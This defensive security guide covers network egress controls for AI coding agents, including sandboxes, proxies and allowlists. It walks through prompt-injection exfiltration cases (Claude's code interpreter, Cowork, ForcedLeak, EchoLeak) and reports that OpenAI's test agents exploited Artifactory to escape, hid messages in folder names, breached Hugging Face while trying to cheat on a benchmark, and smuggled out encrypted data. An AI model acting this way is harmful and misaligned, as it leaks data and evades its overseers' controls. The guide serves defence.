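A sandbox can block every ordinary connection and still leak data through DNS lookups. In March 2026, the security company BeyondTrust showed this for Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service in which AI agents run code. Amazon Web Services (AWS) had advertised the service's sandbox mode as completely isolated, but *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that code in the sandbox could still look up domain names.

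A DNS lookup can carry data out, and the server's reply can carry a command back in. A 32-character access key fits easily into a single lookup. BeyondTrust's researchers used such an exchange to run commands in the sandbox and read files from the customer's cloud storage. The attack started with a data file whose planted instructions influenced the code the agent wrote. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Flaw in AWS Bedrock Code Interpreter Raises Alarms*, the environment still reported network access as disabled.

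The damage depended on what the sandbox was allowed to read. The default role in AWS's starter kit could let it read every storage bucket in the account and every secret in the account's password store. With a narrower role, the same open route would have exposed much less.

BeyondTrust had told AWS about the problem in September 2025. According to The Hacker News, AWS replied that the sandbox was working as intended and changed its documentation to say that the mode allows DNS lookups. It advised customers who needed complete isolation to use VPC mode, which places the code in a private network the customer controls. It also recommended a DNS firewall, which filters lookups by domain name.

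Customers no longer depend on that advice to close this route. BeyondTrust, which found the problem, says in an update of 22 April 2026 that AWS has taken further steps and that stealing data through lookups is no longer possible. BeyondTrust had no obvious reason to declare the problem solved too early.

A DNS filter is a weak defense on its own. It blocks lookups of unlisted names, but a program that already has a server's numeric address can connect without a lookup. The filter also has to allow lookups under permitted domains, and the servers that answer for those domains receive the full names, including any data encoded in them. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't need a separate DNS filter, because only the proxy can make lookups.

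### When the filter doesn't start

Software can fail open, meaning it lets traffic through when its protection breaks or can't start. Claude Code does this by default. Anthropic says it runs commands without a sandbox if, for example, a Linux system lacks a package that the sandbox needs. The same happens on native Windows, where the sandbox isn't available. A developer who has turned the sandbox on could therefore have no network filter, even though every command works normally.

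Several other defaults also favour finishing the task over keeping the filter closed. Claude Code has a stricter setting for each:

| Situation | Default behaviour | Stricter setting |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start | Commands run without it | `failIfUnavailable: true` makes Claude Code exit at startup |
| A command fails in the sandbox | Claude may retry it outside | `allowUnsandboxedCommands: false` disables the retry |
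| A command contacts an unlisted host | The permission mode determines what happens; the mode that skips permission checks allows the connection | `strictAllowlist: true` refuses the connection |
| Masking finds no secret in a credential file | Commands can read the real file | `onExtractNoMatch: "deny"` |

The first two settings are easy to confuse. Disabling retries keeps commands inside a sandbox that is running, but does nothing if the sandbox never started. A company that treats the sandbox as a security requirement needs both settings. Commands the developer has explicitly exempted still run outside the sandbox, so the company has to review the list of exemptions separately.

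The location of the settings also matters because a repository can contain its own Claude Code settings, which a contributor can change. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on even if the developer had disabled them. In three other reported flaws, Anthropic found that Claude Code had acted on files in a newly opened project before asking whether the developer trusted the project. A company using Claude Code should deliver these settings centrally, so that neither a repository nor an individual developer can reverse them.

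A filter can also work correctly and still allow nearly everything. New Docker sandboxes permit all internet traffic by default, blocking only connections to local and private networks. This protects the company's internal servers from the agent, but would let our coding agent send the key directly to the stranger. Docker's policy names also make it easier to choose the wrong policy. In its documentation, "allowlist mode" permits everything not on a blocklist, and "denylist mode" blocks everything not on an allowlist, which is the reverse of how most security writers use these terms. Our company needs the `--policy deny` setting.

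### The choice for the coding agent

For the bug fix, the company should run the whole agent in a small virtual machine with no direct internet connection. A private link should connect the machine to a proxy on the host that terminates TLS and refuses any destination not on its allowlist. This takes more work than turning on Claude Code's built-in sandbox, but the extra work is justified in this example.

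Running the whole agent in the virtual machine also forces requests from the fetch tool and the local tool servers through the proxy, which the shell sandbox would not do. A container could do the same, but the virtual machine's separate kernel makes it harder for malicious code to escape, and the agent will install packages written by strangers. The agent will also read the public issue, which is untrusted content, and Anthropic considers stronger isolation than an ordinary container often worthwhile when an agent processes such content.

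Removing the direct connection also makes the filter fail closed without relying on a setting. If the proxy crashes, the agent can't download packages or even call its model, so the developer will notice immediately. The built-in sandbox needs the right settings on every laptop to do something similar, and the agent may work normally even if those settings are wrong. The virtual machine should also have no DNS resolver of its own. The proxy can look up each permitted name instead, as Claude Code's proxy does.

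TLS termination is worth the trouble here mainly because of GitHub. The company's private repository, the public issue and the stranger's own repositories may all share a hostname, so a proxy that filters by hostname has to treat them alike. A decrypting proxy can at least tell apart their full addresses and the kinds of request the agent makes. It can also hold the access key outside the virtual machine and add it only to requests for the service that needs it. If fixing the bug doesn't require that service, the company should not supply the key at all.

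The proxy's rules, certificates and logs belong on the host, where the agent can't change them. A company using the agent also needs those logs to find out what it tried to reach, because the virtual machine that contains the agent can keep out the company's security monitoring software, as Anthropic found with Cowork. A company could start with Docker's sandboxes, which already provide a small virtual machine and a decrypting proxy on the host, but it would have to change the default policy and accept that the network controls are experimental.

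If managing certificates is too much work at first, the company can put an ordinary hostname proxy in the same position. The proxy would still block the request to the stranger's server, whichever tool in the virtual machine the agent used, and code from a bad package would still have no direct way around it. The company would lose the protection against domain fronting and any control over what the agent does on GitHub. It would also need another way to keep the access key from the agent, such as a separate tool outside the virtual machine that makes the authenticated requests.

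## Choosing which destinations to allow

Security teams usually start from default deny, in which the proxy on the host blocks every destination the company hasn't listed. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how egress controls affected the company's red team during six months of attacks on agents. Without them, the testers could open a direct connection out of an agent's environment and run commands through it. With a tight allowlist, they had to do everything by talking to the agent, which was slower and less reliable because agents began refusing and the testers had to restart sessions. They still obtained some credentials, which agents revealed in the chat. NVIDIA gives no success rates, so these findings rest on the judgment of experienced testers.

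### Four grades of policy

How well a policy protects data depends largely on how much of each request the agent can choose. An agent that can choose the whole address can write a secret into it. The table compares four policies from strictest to loosest.

| Policy | What the agent can choose | What it stops | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No live network | Which stored pages to read | All direct requests to outside servers | Pages may be out of date, and the agent can't install packages or use live services |
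| Exact URLs | Which address to load from a fixed set | Secrets written into an address, even on a trusted site | New, private and personalised pages fail or need approval |
| Named domains | Any address on a listed host | Requests to unlisted servers | Someone has to maintain the list, and tasks can fail when it is incomplete |
| Open access with a blocklist | Almost any address on the internet | Requests to servers already known to be harmful | Very little |

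A blocklist would not protect the access key in our example, because the stranger can register a new domain that no list of harmful sites contains yet. AWS's *Prevent data exfiltration* describes managed lists of dangerous domains and filters for categories of site, which can catch malware that reuses known servers. For agents, though, AWS recommends allowing only the specific endpoints they need.

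A short blocklist is more useful when combined with an allowlist, if someone has to approve requests to unlisted domains. OpenAI (2026) runs Codex this way internally, allowing expected destinations, requiring approval for unfamiliar ones, and always blocking a few. The company's sample configuration blocks pastebin.com, where anyone can publish text, so developers don't have to judge requests to that site in the middle of a task.

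An agent's different routes to the network can also have different policies. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's shell commands have no network access by default on a developer's computer. Codex's search tool still works, but it returns results from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages.

### OpenAI's exact-URL rule

Chat assistants need to read far more of the web than any company could list by hand. OpenAI's answer, published in January 2026, is to approve individual addresses instead of sites. The check has four steps:

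1. A crawler explores the public web, much as a search engine does, and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations or accounts.
2. When an agent is about to load an address automatically, the system looks for that exact address in the crawler's record.
3. If the address is there, the agent loads it.
4. If it isn't, the system either tells the agent to try another website or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The page then opens only if the user agrees.

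The check works because the crawler had no access to the conversation. Suppose the stranger wants an agent to request an address that ends in the company's access key. The check allows the request only if that address was already on the public web. The stranger doesn't know the key, so they would have to publish a page for every possible key. For a 128-bit key, that is 2^128 pages, or about 3.4 × 10^38. The check therefore blocks the request even if the crawler has indexed the rest of the stranger's site. It would also block such a request to a site that everyone trusts.

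One reason OpenAI gives for not simply trusting well-known domains is that many legitimate sites redirect visitors, so a check of the first address may approve a request that ends at an attacker's server. OpenAI's own earlier check had this flaw. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (2025) reports that the check always approved addresses on bing.com. Bing's search results use bing.com links that redirect to other sites, so Tenable could use such a link to make ChatGPT load an image from a site of Tenable's choice. Rehberger, in Embrace The Red, dates the fix to around August 2025.

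OpenAI's other reason is that people visit many sites outside any list of popular ones. A strict list would produce frequent warnings, and people who see many false alarms learn to click through them. This matters less for our coding agent because it needs only a few sites to fix a bug, so its list of domains can be strict without producing many warnings.

The rule is meant only to stop an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the addresses it fetches. It doesn't make a page trustworthy or remove instructions planted there. According to Rehberger's summary of OpenAI's technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*, an address typed by the user also counts as safe for that chat, and an agent can still leak a little data by choosing which public addresses to visit.

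A proxy that applies the rule also has to limit the rest of the request, since a request to a harmless address can carry source code in its body. The rule fits a tool that reads web pages much better than a shell that runs git. The company's private repository should never appear in a public crawl, so the check would reject every request for it.

Anthropic uses a different source of approved addresses for the web fetch tool in Claude's chat product. As Willison (2026) explains, the tool could load addresses that the user had entered or that Claude's search tool had returned. It could also follow links on pages it had already fetched, and the researcher Ayush Paul found that this exception undid the protection. His site offered the agent a new set of links at each step, and the agent's choices spelled out the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem,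 and it has since removed the exception. The strength of such a rule therefore depends on who can add approved addresses once the agent has seen private data, and the rule is much weaker if the owner of a page the agent is reading can do so.

Anthropic had already warned developers to use their version of the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive (quoted in Willison, 2025).

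### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode replaces live browsing with cached copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live request outside OpenAI's network. If planted instructions cause ChatGPT to request an address that contains a secret, the request never reaches the attacker's server. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) presents the mode as an optional setting for people at unusual risk, such as executives and security teams, and says most users don't need it. OpenAI launched it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June.

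OpenAI turns off features for which it can't give a firm guarantee. Deep Research and agent mode stop working, ChatGPT can't download files, and users can't give network access to code written in Canvas, ChatGPT's editing workspace. ChatGPT may also stop showing images in its answers, and search results may be old or missing. Users can still upload files and generate images.

Connected apps are harder to handle, because a company may depend on them. OpenAI ranks the apps' actions by risk to help administrators decide which to allow:

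| Action | Risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or writing through an untrusted app | High | The app itself may pass on what it receives |
| Writing through a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High | An attacker could read the data there |
| Writing through a trusted app when only trusted people can see the result | Medium | The action still leaves something behind |
| Reading through a trusted app | Medium, but lower than writing | It changes nothing outsiders could read, but gives the agent sensitive data that an attacker may want |
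| Searching an index that an administrator manages | Medium | It avoids some live requests but can still expose sensitive data |

OpenAI advises against the high-risk actions and urges caution with the rest. For writing through a trusted app, the rating depends on who can see the effect, and an administrator who isn't sure should assume that an attacker can. This test is also useful outside ChatGPT. A comment on a public GitHub issue and a change to a private repository may go through the same app and hostname, but under this ranking the comment is high risk and the private change is medium risk.

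On personal accounts, the user can turn Lockdown Mode off for a single chat. It therefore gives firm protection against attacks that deceive the model, but less against attacks that trick the user into turning it off.

### Writing an allowlist for one task

A coding agent usually needs some live internet access, so most companies will end up with a list of allowed domains. The following procedure keeps that list short.

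1. Record what the task needs. The company can run a similar task behind a proxy that logs every destination, and then review the log. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns that finding the right domains may take some trial and error. The recording should use an issue written by an employee and contain no real secrets. If it used the stranger's issue, the stranger's server could appear in the log, and a hurried reviewer might add it to the list.

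2. Do as much as possible before the agent starts. Codex's cloud version runs a setup script with full internet access to install packages, then cuts the connection before the agent begins. It also removes the secrets that the script used. This protects them from a deceived agent, but a malicious package could steal them during setup, when they are present and the network is open. The company should therefore filter the setup phase as well and give it only the credentials it needs.

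3. Grant entries for each task separately. A shared list grows until it covers the needs of every project, and each agent can then reach all of it. PromptArmor's *Configuring Codex Securely Across Every Platform and Use Case* (2026) recommends a new environment with its own vetted list for each use of Codex's cloud version. On GitHub, the firewall for the Copilot coding agent combines an organisation's list with each repository's own, and a repository can't delete the organisation's entries. Organisation-wide lists should therefore contain only what every project needs.

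4. Name exact hosts where possible. A wildcard permits every present and future subdomain, including any that the domain's owner rents to strangers. The notation also differs between products. In Codex's local proxy, `example.com` permits only that host, `*.example.com` permits only its subdomains, and `**.example.com` permits both. In GitHub's firewall, a plain `example.com` already includes all subdomains. Copying a list from one product to the other can widen it without changing a character.

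5. Restrict paths and methods if the proxy can see them, which for encrypted traffic requires TLS termination. GitHub's firewall accepts a full address as an entry and then permits only that path and whatever lies beneath it. Codex's cloud version can limit requests to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS, the methods that programs normally use to read. This would stop the example attack in OpenAI's own documentation, where an issue tricks Codex into uploading the latest commit message with POST. It would not stop a GET request with a 32-character key in its address. It also breaks some reading, since git uses POST even to download a repository over HTTPS.

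6. Check every redirect against the list. A proxy does this automatically when the program in the sandbox follows the redirect, because the program then makes a new request. A fetch tool that runs on someone else's server has to repeat the check itself. Legitimate downloads often redirect as well, so the recording should show where they end up.

7. Give every entry an expiry date. A project can stop using a service whose domain later lapses, and the next person to register that domain will inherit the permission. GitHub's list takes only addresses, and Codex's takes domains marked as allowed or denied, so the company has to track the dates elsewhere. The simplest way is to delete the whole environment, list included, when the task ends.

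### Asking the user about new domains

Many products ask the developer whether to allow an unlisted domain. Administrators then don't have to predict every legitimate site in advance, and the developer can catch requests that don't fit the task. For example, a developer who asked for a bug fix has good reason to refuse a connection to an unknown server.

Asking the developer to approve destinations works only while the developer reads the questions. NVIDIA warns of habituation, in which people approve risky actions without looking because they have approved so many harmless ones. Anthropic saw the same pattern among Claude Code's users. A question that shows only a hostname also makes it hard for the developer to judge whether the request is safe. OpenAI's check in ChatGPT can show the user the data a request would send, which is easier to judge, at least when the agent hasn't encoded it.

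NVIDIA and OpenAI disagree about how long an approval should last. OpenAI lets its developers approve an action once or approve that type of action for the rest of the session. NVIDIA considers it inadequate to let one approval cover later actions, and wants a new decision each time an agent crosses the sandbox's limits. NVIDIA's rule is safer for any single request, since the first request to a site may be harmless and the second may carry a secret key. But it also asks developers for more approvals, which makes them more likely to approve out of habit. The rule is practical only if a good allowlist makes these requests for approval rare. NVIDIA recommends such an allowlist, along with company-wide blocklists that developers can't override.

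Codex can also send these questions to another model, which spares the developer many interruptions. This reviewer examines only actions that already need approval, and refuses those it rates as critical. If it crashes or times out, the action doesn't run, which is the safer outcome. But the reviewer also receives recent context from the session, which in our example could include the stranger's text. NVIDIA's red team found that attackers could routinely get past defenses that relied on a model's judgement. A company could reasonably use such a reviewer for minor decisions, but should not let it add destinations for an agent that handles secrets.

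The alternative is a list that only administrators can change. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced this option in April. An organisation can force the firewall on for all its repositories, maintain a common list and forbid repositories from adding to it. When a task needs a new site, the developer then has to wait for an administrator, perhaps for hours, but the decision goes to someone who isn't trying to finish the task. Agents that run overnight or in automated builds may have nobody to ask, so the filter should block unlisted domains and log them for review.

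### What the products permit by default

OpenAI and GitHub have chosen different starting points. The table shows their documented defaults as of mid-2026.

| Product | Access while the agent works | How it can widen |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on a developer's computer | None for shell commands; cached results for web search | A user can turn on network access, which is unrestricted unless the network proxy is also on |
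| Codex in OpenAI's cloud | None once setup has finished | A user can choose an empty list to fill in, a preset list of about 70 domains, or the whole internet |
| GitHub's Copilot coding agent | GitHub's own hosts and a recommended list of package sources | Repository administrators can add entries or turn the firewall off, unless the organisation forbids it |

Codex is stricter at the start, but it has separate settings for network access and the proxy (first row of the table), which creates a risk that is easy to miss. Turning on the proxy alone has no effect because commands still have no network access, while turning on network access alone lets commands connect to any server. A developer who only wants to install one package could go from no access to full access by changing a single setting. With both settings on, the proxy allows no connections until someone adds a domain.

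The preset lists save work but permit far more destinations than one task needs. Codex's "Common dependencies" list covers package sources for more than a dozen programming languages, along with GitHub, GitLab, google.com, microsoft.com and azure.com. PromptArmor rates it as high risk, partly because attackers know that many users will choose it. The firm cites an attack by Rehberger that used azure.com to take data out of Codex, and said in May 2026 that the attack still worked. PromptArmor rates unrestricted access as critical risk and a list that starts empty as medium risk, since users may add unsafe sites to it.

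GitHub's recommended list allows access to operating system packages, container images, language registries and the sites where a testing tool downloads browsers. It is on by default because the agent often has to install dependencies. GitHub says that the firewall is not a comprehensive security solution and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

Administrators can also set requirements for Codex on developers' computers that users can't override. PromptArmor points out that OpenAI applies these requirements on a best-effort basis, so Codex runs without them if it can't find a valid requirements file. A company that relies on them should check that they are active on each machine. It is safer still to enforce the list of allowed destinations on a proxy outside the agent's machine, as in the design recommended for our example.

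### What a strict policy costs

The best available figures come from *Permission Denied* (2026), which tested coding agents under hardened security policies. Of 2,051 trials under a strict policy based on standards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 675 had at least one blocked action. Network blocks were the most common, occurring in 500 trials (about 24%), compared with 283 for limits on system privileges and 158 for limits on files.

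Agents that hit a network block tended to keep trying. Trials with any network blocks averaged 10.5 of them, compared with an average of 1.4 privilege blocks in trials that had any. Five of the 88 tasks with verified records accounted for half of all blocked actions, including one that built a graphics program called POV-Ray and one that counted the tokens in a dataset. This suggests that a strict policy interferes little with most coding tasks but a great deal with those that depend on downloads.

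On tasks that the policy affected, failed trials had 2.7 times as many blocked actions as successful ones. The blocks may not have caused the failures, since an agent struggling for some other reason may also try more things and so hit more limits. Because the policy also restricted privileges and files, these figures can't isolate the effect of network rules on success. There seems to be no published measurement of how much an egress allowlist alone reduces a coding agent's success rate.

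The repeated attempts suggest an easy improvement. If the proxy's refusal makes clear that the host isn't on the list, an ordinary agent can stop retrying and report what it needs. An agent looking for a way out could learn from the same message, so the refusal should name only the blocked host and not reveal which hosts are allowed.

### The allowlist for the coding agent

Suppose the company uses Claude Code, the public bug reports belong to a repository called `example-co/shop`, and the bug is in issue 412. Before the agent starts, a setup script copies the private repository into the virtual machine and installs the packages that the project already uses. The script never handles the access key, and it removes its GitHub credential when it finishes. The agent then needs only four entries:

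| Entry | Method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `api.anthropic.com/v1/messages` | POST | The agent can't work without its model |
| `api.github.com/repos/example-co/shop/issues/412` | GET | This address and those beneath it contain the bug report and its comments |
| `registry.npmjs.org` | GET | The agent may need another package to reproduce the bug |
| `nodejs.org/docs/` | GET | The agent may need to look up how a built-in function behaves |

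The stranger's server isn't on the list, so the original attack fails. The agent can't post the key as a comment on the issue either, because the GitHub entry permits only reading. The same restriction would have blocked the public comment in Noma's attack on GitHub's agent service.

The allowlist deliberately omits several services. The agent doesn't need access to the private repository because it already has a copy, and the developer can read the finished change and push it from outside the virtual machine. It doesn't need the service that the access key unlocks to fix the bug. It doesn't need Slack either, because a script on the host can tell the team's channel that the agent has finished.

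The proxy should attach the company's own credential to model calls and reject any other. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a key to a different account with the same provider and have the agent upload files there. GitHub's command-line program normally reads issues with POST requests, so the agent has to request the issue's address directly. NVIDIA recommends installing packages only from validated repositories, and a company that runs its own vetted copy of npm's registry should allow that copy instead of the public one.

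If the company starts with a proxy that sees only hostnames, the second entry would open all of `api.github.com` to reading and writing. In that case, the developer should save the issue as a text file during setup and leave GitHub off the list. With either proxy, the entries should expire when the developer closes the task, or after one day if nobody closes it. If the agent needs a fifth site, the developer can add it with its own reason and the same expiry.

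## Leaks through permitted services

Three of the four entries on the coding agent's allowlist belong to Anthropic, GitHub and npm, where anyone can open an account and strangers' data goes to the same addresses as the company's own. The allowlist therefore controls which organisation's servers receive a request, but not which of that organisation's users can read the contents or where the servers might send them next. In all the cases below, data or agents got out through a destination that someone had deliberately allowed.

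### Outsiders with accounts on the same service

In autumn 2025, Anthropic let Claude's code interpreter, the sandbox where its chat product runs code, make network requests. The default setting, "Package managers only", permitted a short list of hosts. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Johann Rehberger wondered whether an attacker could use the first host on the list, `api.anthropic.com`, to reach the attacker's own Anthropic account.

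Anthropic's API stores each uploaded file in the account whose API key is sent with the request. Rehberger placed instructions and his own key in a document. When the victim asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude saved the victim's latest chat to a file and uploaded it to Rehberger's account. One upload can hold up to 30 megabytes, enough for a ten-megabyte repository.

The attack worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for some time, apparently because a visible key looked suspicious. Rehberger eventually found a version of the instructions that it accepted. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope because it considered the problem a model safety issue. Five days later, it told him that closing the report had been a mistake and that such flaws do count as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's documentation already advised users to watch Claude and stop it if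 it used data unexpectedly, but this offers little protection against a single quick upload.

Rehberger proposed letting the sandbox communicate only with the logged-in user's account. Less than three months later, the same attack worked in Cowork. In PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, the victim connects a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploads a file with hidden instructions. Willison (2026) points out that Cowork already limited outbound traffic to a list of domains, including Anthropic's own. Cowork's decrypting proxy closes this route by accepting only the token issued for the session, as described earlier.

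Other shared services have the same weakness. For example, all of Amazon's storage customers can use the host `s3.amazonaws.com`, so a rule that allows this host also allows access to an attacker's storage. *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data*, trackr.live's guide to detecting such leaks, recommends that an allowlist entry specify the host, path and resource owner.

### Places where outsiders can read

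An agent can leak data by writing it somewhere an outsider can read. In Noma's attack on GitHub's agent service, the agent posted the data in a public comment. Docker warns users of its filter that allowing `github.com` also allows the content that GitHub's users publish there, which an agent could use to take data out.

Some software has shared spaces that are harder to recognise as a risk than public comments, because nobody thinks of writing to them as publishing. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 on its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, describes one such space. OpenAI's agents installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog program that keeps internal copies of packages from public registries. On 12 May 2026, an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents began finding such notes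 the next day, and the exchange grew into a message board. Many of the agents used the same credential, which already let them write to Artifactory, so they did not have to exploit a flaw to build the board.

In early July, after agents had used Artifactory for a more serious breach, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and restricted the requests that agents could make. By 8 July, agents were leaving messages in the names of folders instead. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) explains that the agents needed only the permissions for installing packages to do this. They created the folders in Artifactory's cache, and the program isn't designed to hide one user's activity from another. An agent that is only allowed to download from a service with a shared cache can therefore sometimes write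 to it as well.

The readers of this board were other agents at OpenAI, but some of the same agents later used public pages too. One took a private 16-megabyte archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face. The encryption would also have defeated content inspection that looked for recognisable data.

A sharing link can expose a file that no one has posted publicly. In May, Willison (2026) relayed a finding that a Microsoft agent's messages could leak data through images. OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage service, can create download links that work without a login, so an attacker who obtains one can fetch the file from Microsoft. Only the short link might pass through the victim company's filter, however large the file is.

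The best fix is to have something other than the agent publish its output. The agent can write its comment to a file, and a developer can read it and then post it. If the agent has to post without review, its account should be able to read only what the audience is already allowed to see. If the agent in Noma's attack had used an account limited to the public repository, it could still have posted a comment, but it could not have read any private files to include. Internal services that several agents share need separate credentials and storage for each agent.

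### Names that lapse and services that forward

An allowlist stores names, and the server behind a name can change after someone approves the name. SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes ForcedLeak, an attack on Agentforce that Noma discovered. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for agents that work with customer records. The attacker submits a public enquiry form containing instructions for the agent. When an employee later asks the agent to process the enquiry, the agent collects email addresses from the customer records and puts them in an image URL.

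Salesforce defended against leaks through images with a content security policy (CSP), which tells the browser which sites a page may load content from. But the policy still permitted every subdomain of `my-salesforce-cms.com`, a domain whose registration had expired. Willison (2025) reports that Noma's researchers registered the domain. The browser then allowed Salesforce pages to load content from their server.

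Noma reported the problem on 28 July 2025 and Salesforce introduced a new control on 8 September, according to ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection*. Salesforce also took the domain back. The new control checks the addresses in the agents' output against a list of trusted URLs (The Hacker News, 2025). This closes gaps elsewhere in the product, but it would fail in the same way if a domain on the new list lapsed. A company should regularly check who owns each domain on its list. It should also delete entries that no legitimate request has used for months, since an abandoned domain is most likely to expire unnoticed.

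The EchoLeak vulnerability (CVE-2025-32711) allowed data to leak through a domain that belonged to Microsoft. The security firm Aim Security found in January 2025 that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, place internal data in an image address. Copilot's content security policy (CSP) blocked images from unknown servers but allowed a Microsoft Teams preview service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Microsoft, as the policy permitted, and Microsoft's server passed the data to the attacker.

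Checking redirects doesn't prevent leaks through a forwarding service, because the service sends the next request from its own network, where the customer has no filter.

Reddy and Gujral (2025) report in *EchoLeak* that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and found no sign that anyone had used it against real victims. They also rate eight possible defenses, based on published accounts and not on experiments of their own. In their table, they credit a strict CSP with blocking the route through Teams. But Copilot already had a CSP with an allowlist, and a stricter one would have helped only if someone had realized that the Teams address forwarded requests and removed it from the allowlist.

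Another of their proposals does not depend on that discovery. The application sends all images through its own proxy, which accepts only addresses with a valid signature and a short lifetime. If only the application can create signatures, an address the model makes up won't have a valid one, whatever its domain.

In June 2026, the security firm Varonis disclosed a similar leak in the enterprise version of Copilot. According to trackr.live, this leak went through Bing's image search, another service that the policy allowed and that fetched addresses supplied to it. So Copilot could still reach at least one forwarding service a year after Microsoft repaired EchoLeak.

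To find such services before an attacker does, the defender has to check what each permitted service does when a request contains another address. Link previews, image converters, translation pages and screenshot tools may fetch that address. If the company needs only part of such a service, the proxy can allow the necessary paths and block the rest. A CSP is less suitable for this because browsers ignore the path part of its rules after a redirect, as trackr.live notes.

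### A permitted service that agents took over

A package proxy fetches software from the internet for machines without their own internet access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents used one such proxy, Artifactory, to get out of their test environment.

OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which measures how well models can find and exploit security flaws. The agents' containers had no direct internet connection. Beginning on 8 July, agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then found credentials that users of Hugging Face and other services had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for ways to cheat on the test. They ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

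Wijk and colleagues, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They spent six days at OpenAI and had access to over a thousand full transcripts, but there was so much material that they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI's report gives a longer history of the escape than GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), which presents it as the work of about an hour. Agents in a training run reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. From 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run had administrator access to it. A monitoring tool raised an alarm the next day, but the staff on call decided the run didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the compromised installation offline on 5 July and blocked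 the vulnerable functions over that day and the next. Testing resumed on 7 July, and within two days agents had found another way through. OpenAI had closed the holes it knew about, but Artifactory could still reach the internet and untrusted agents could still reach Artifactory.

The incident proves that agents can do this, but it is poor evidence of how often they would. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers its products use to block dangerous cyber work, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning than its products do, and it had unintentionally given many agents impossible tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, models attacked infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions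 and surrounding software from its products. An agent fixing an ordinary bug has much less reason to attack a package proxy, but a malicious package inside the sandbox might still attack it without the model's help.

GitLab's most useful recommendation is to limit the package proxy's own outbound connections to the registries it serves. An agent that takes over the proxy gains whatever access the proxy has, so this limit helps even against undiscovered flaws. A separate firewall has to enforce it, because an attacker who controls the proxy can change the proxy's settings. An attacker with an account on one of those registries might still be able to send data there, but the limit would have kept OpenAI's agents away from most of the internet.

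GitLab also advises blocking every function that a program installing packages never uses, including administration, configuration and the renewal of access tokens. The proxy's operator should treat it as internet-facing, patching it and restricting access as if any stranger could connect. Willison (2026) points out in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Anyone who runs Artifactory therefore has updates to install. Monitoring is unusually practical here because normal traffic consists of short connections and small downloads. Large outbound transfers or calls to an administrative function should raise an alarm.

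OpenAI removed Artifactory from this research environment. It now requires high-risk agents to run in virtual machines behind two independent layers of network controls, and it is adding safeguards to stop a compromised service from creating new routes out.

The company in our example should apply the same lessons to its filtering proxy, which the agent's virtual machine can always reach. The proxy's administration page should be unreachable from the virtual machine, and a firewall outside the proxy should limit where the proxy itself can connect.

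### Tying a request to its owner

Several of these leaks relied on a credential that belonged to an outsider or gave the agent more access than its task required. The company can control both kinds of credential if the proxy checks whose account a request will use.

Some business services support tenant restrictions, where a tenant is one customer's separate area within a shared service. The company's proxy adds a header to each login request that lists the tenants its users may enter, and the service refuses logins to any other. The proxy has to terminate TLS to add the header, and must replace any version of it that the agent's code supplies. If a service has no such feature, the proxy can sometimes identify the owner from the address, which may contain the name of a GitHub organisation or a storage bucket. Tenant restrictions don't stop the agent from publishing data from the company's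 own account.

Credential injection works with any service that accepts a key or token in its requests. In the arrangement that our company needs, the proxy handles each request as follows:

1. A program in the sandbox sends a request with no credential or with a placeholder.
2. The proxy checks the host, path and method against its rules.
3. The proxy deletes any credential already in the request.
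4. The proxy adds the company's own credential for that service and forwards the request.

The third step would stop Rehberger's attack, because a proxy that added a credential only when one was missing would forward the attacker's key unchanged. Some services accept credentials in more than one place, so the proxy has to check all of them.

Injection normally requires TLS termination, but Anthropic describes two ways to avoid it. Claude Code can send its model calls unencrypted to a proxy, which adds the key and encrypts the onward connection. For other services, the agent can call a tool that runs outside the sandbox and makes the authenticated request. A git tool, for example, could pass the agent's commands to a proxy that holds the login. Such a tool avoids certificates, but someone has to write it, and it should accept only the few operations the task needs.

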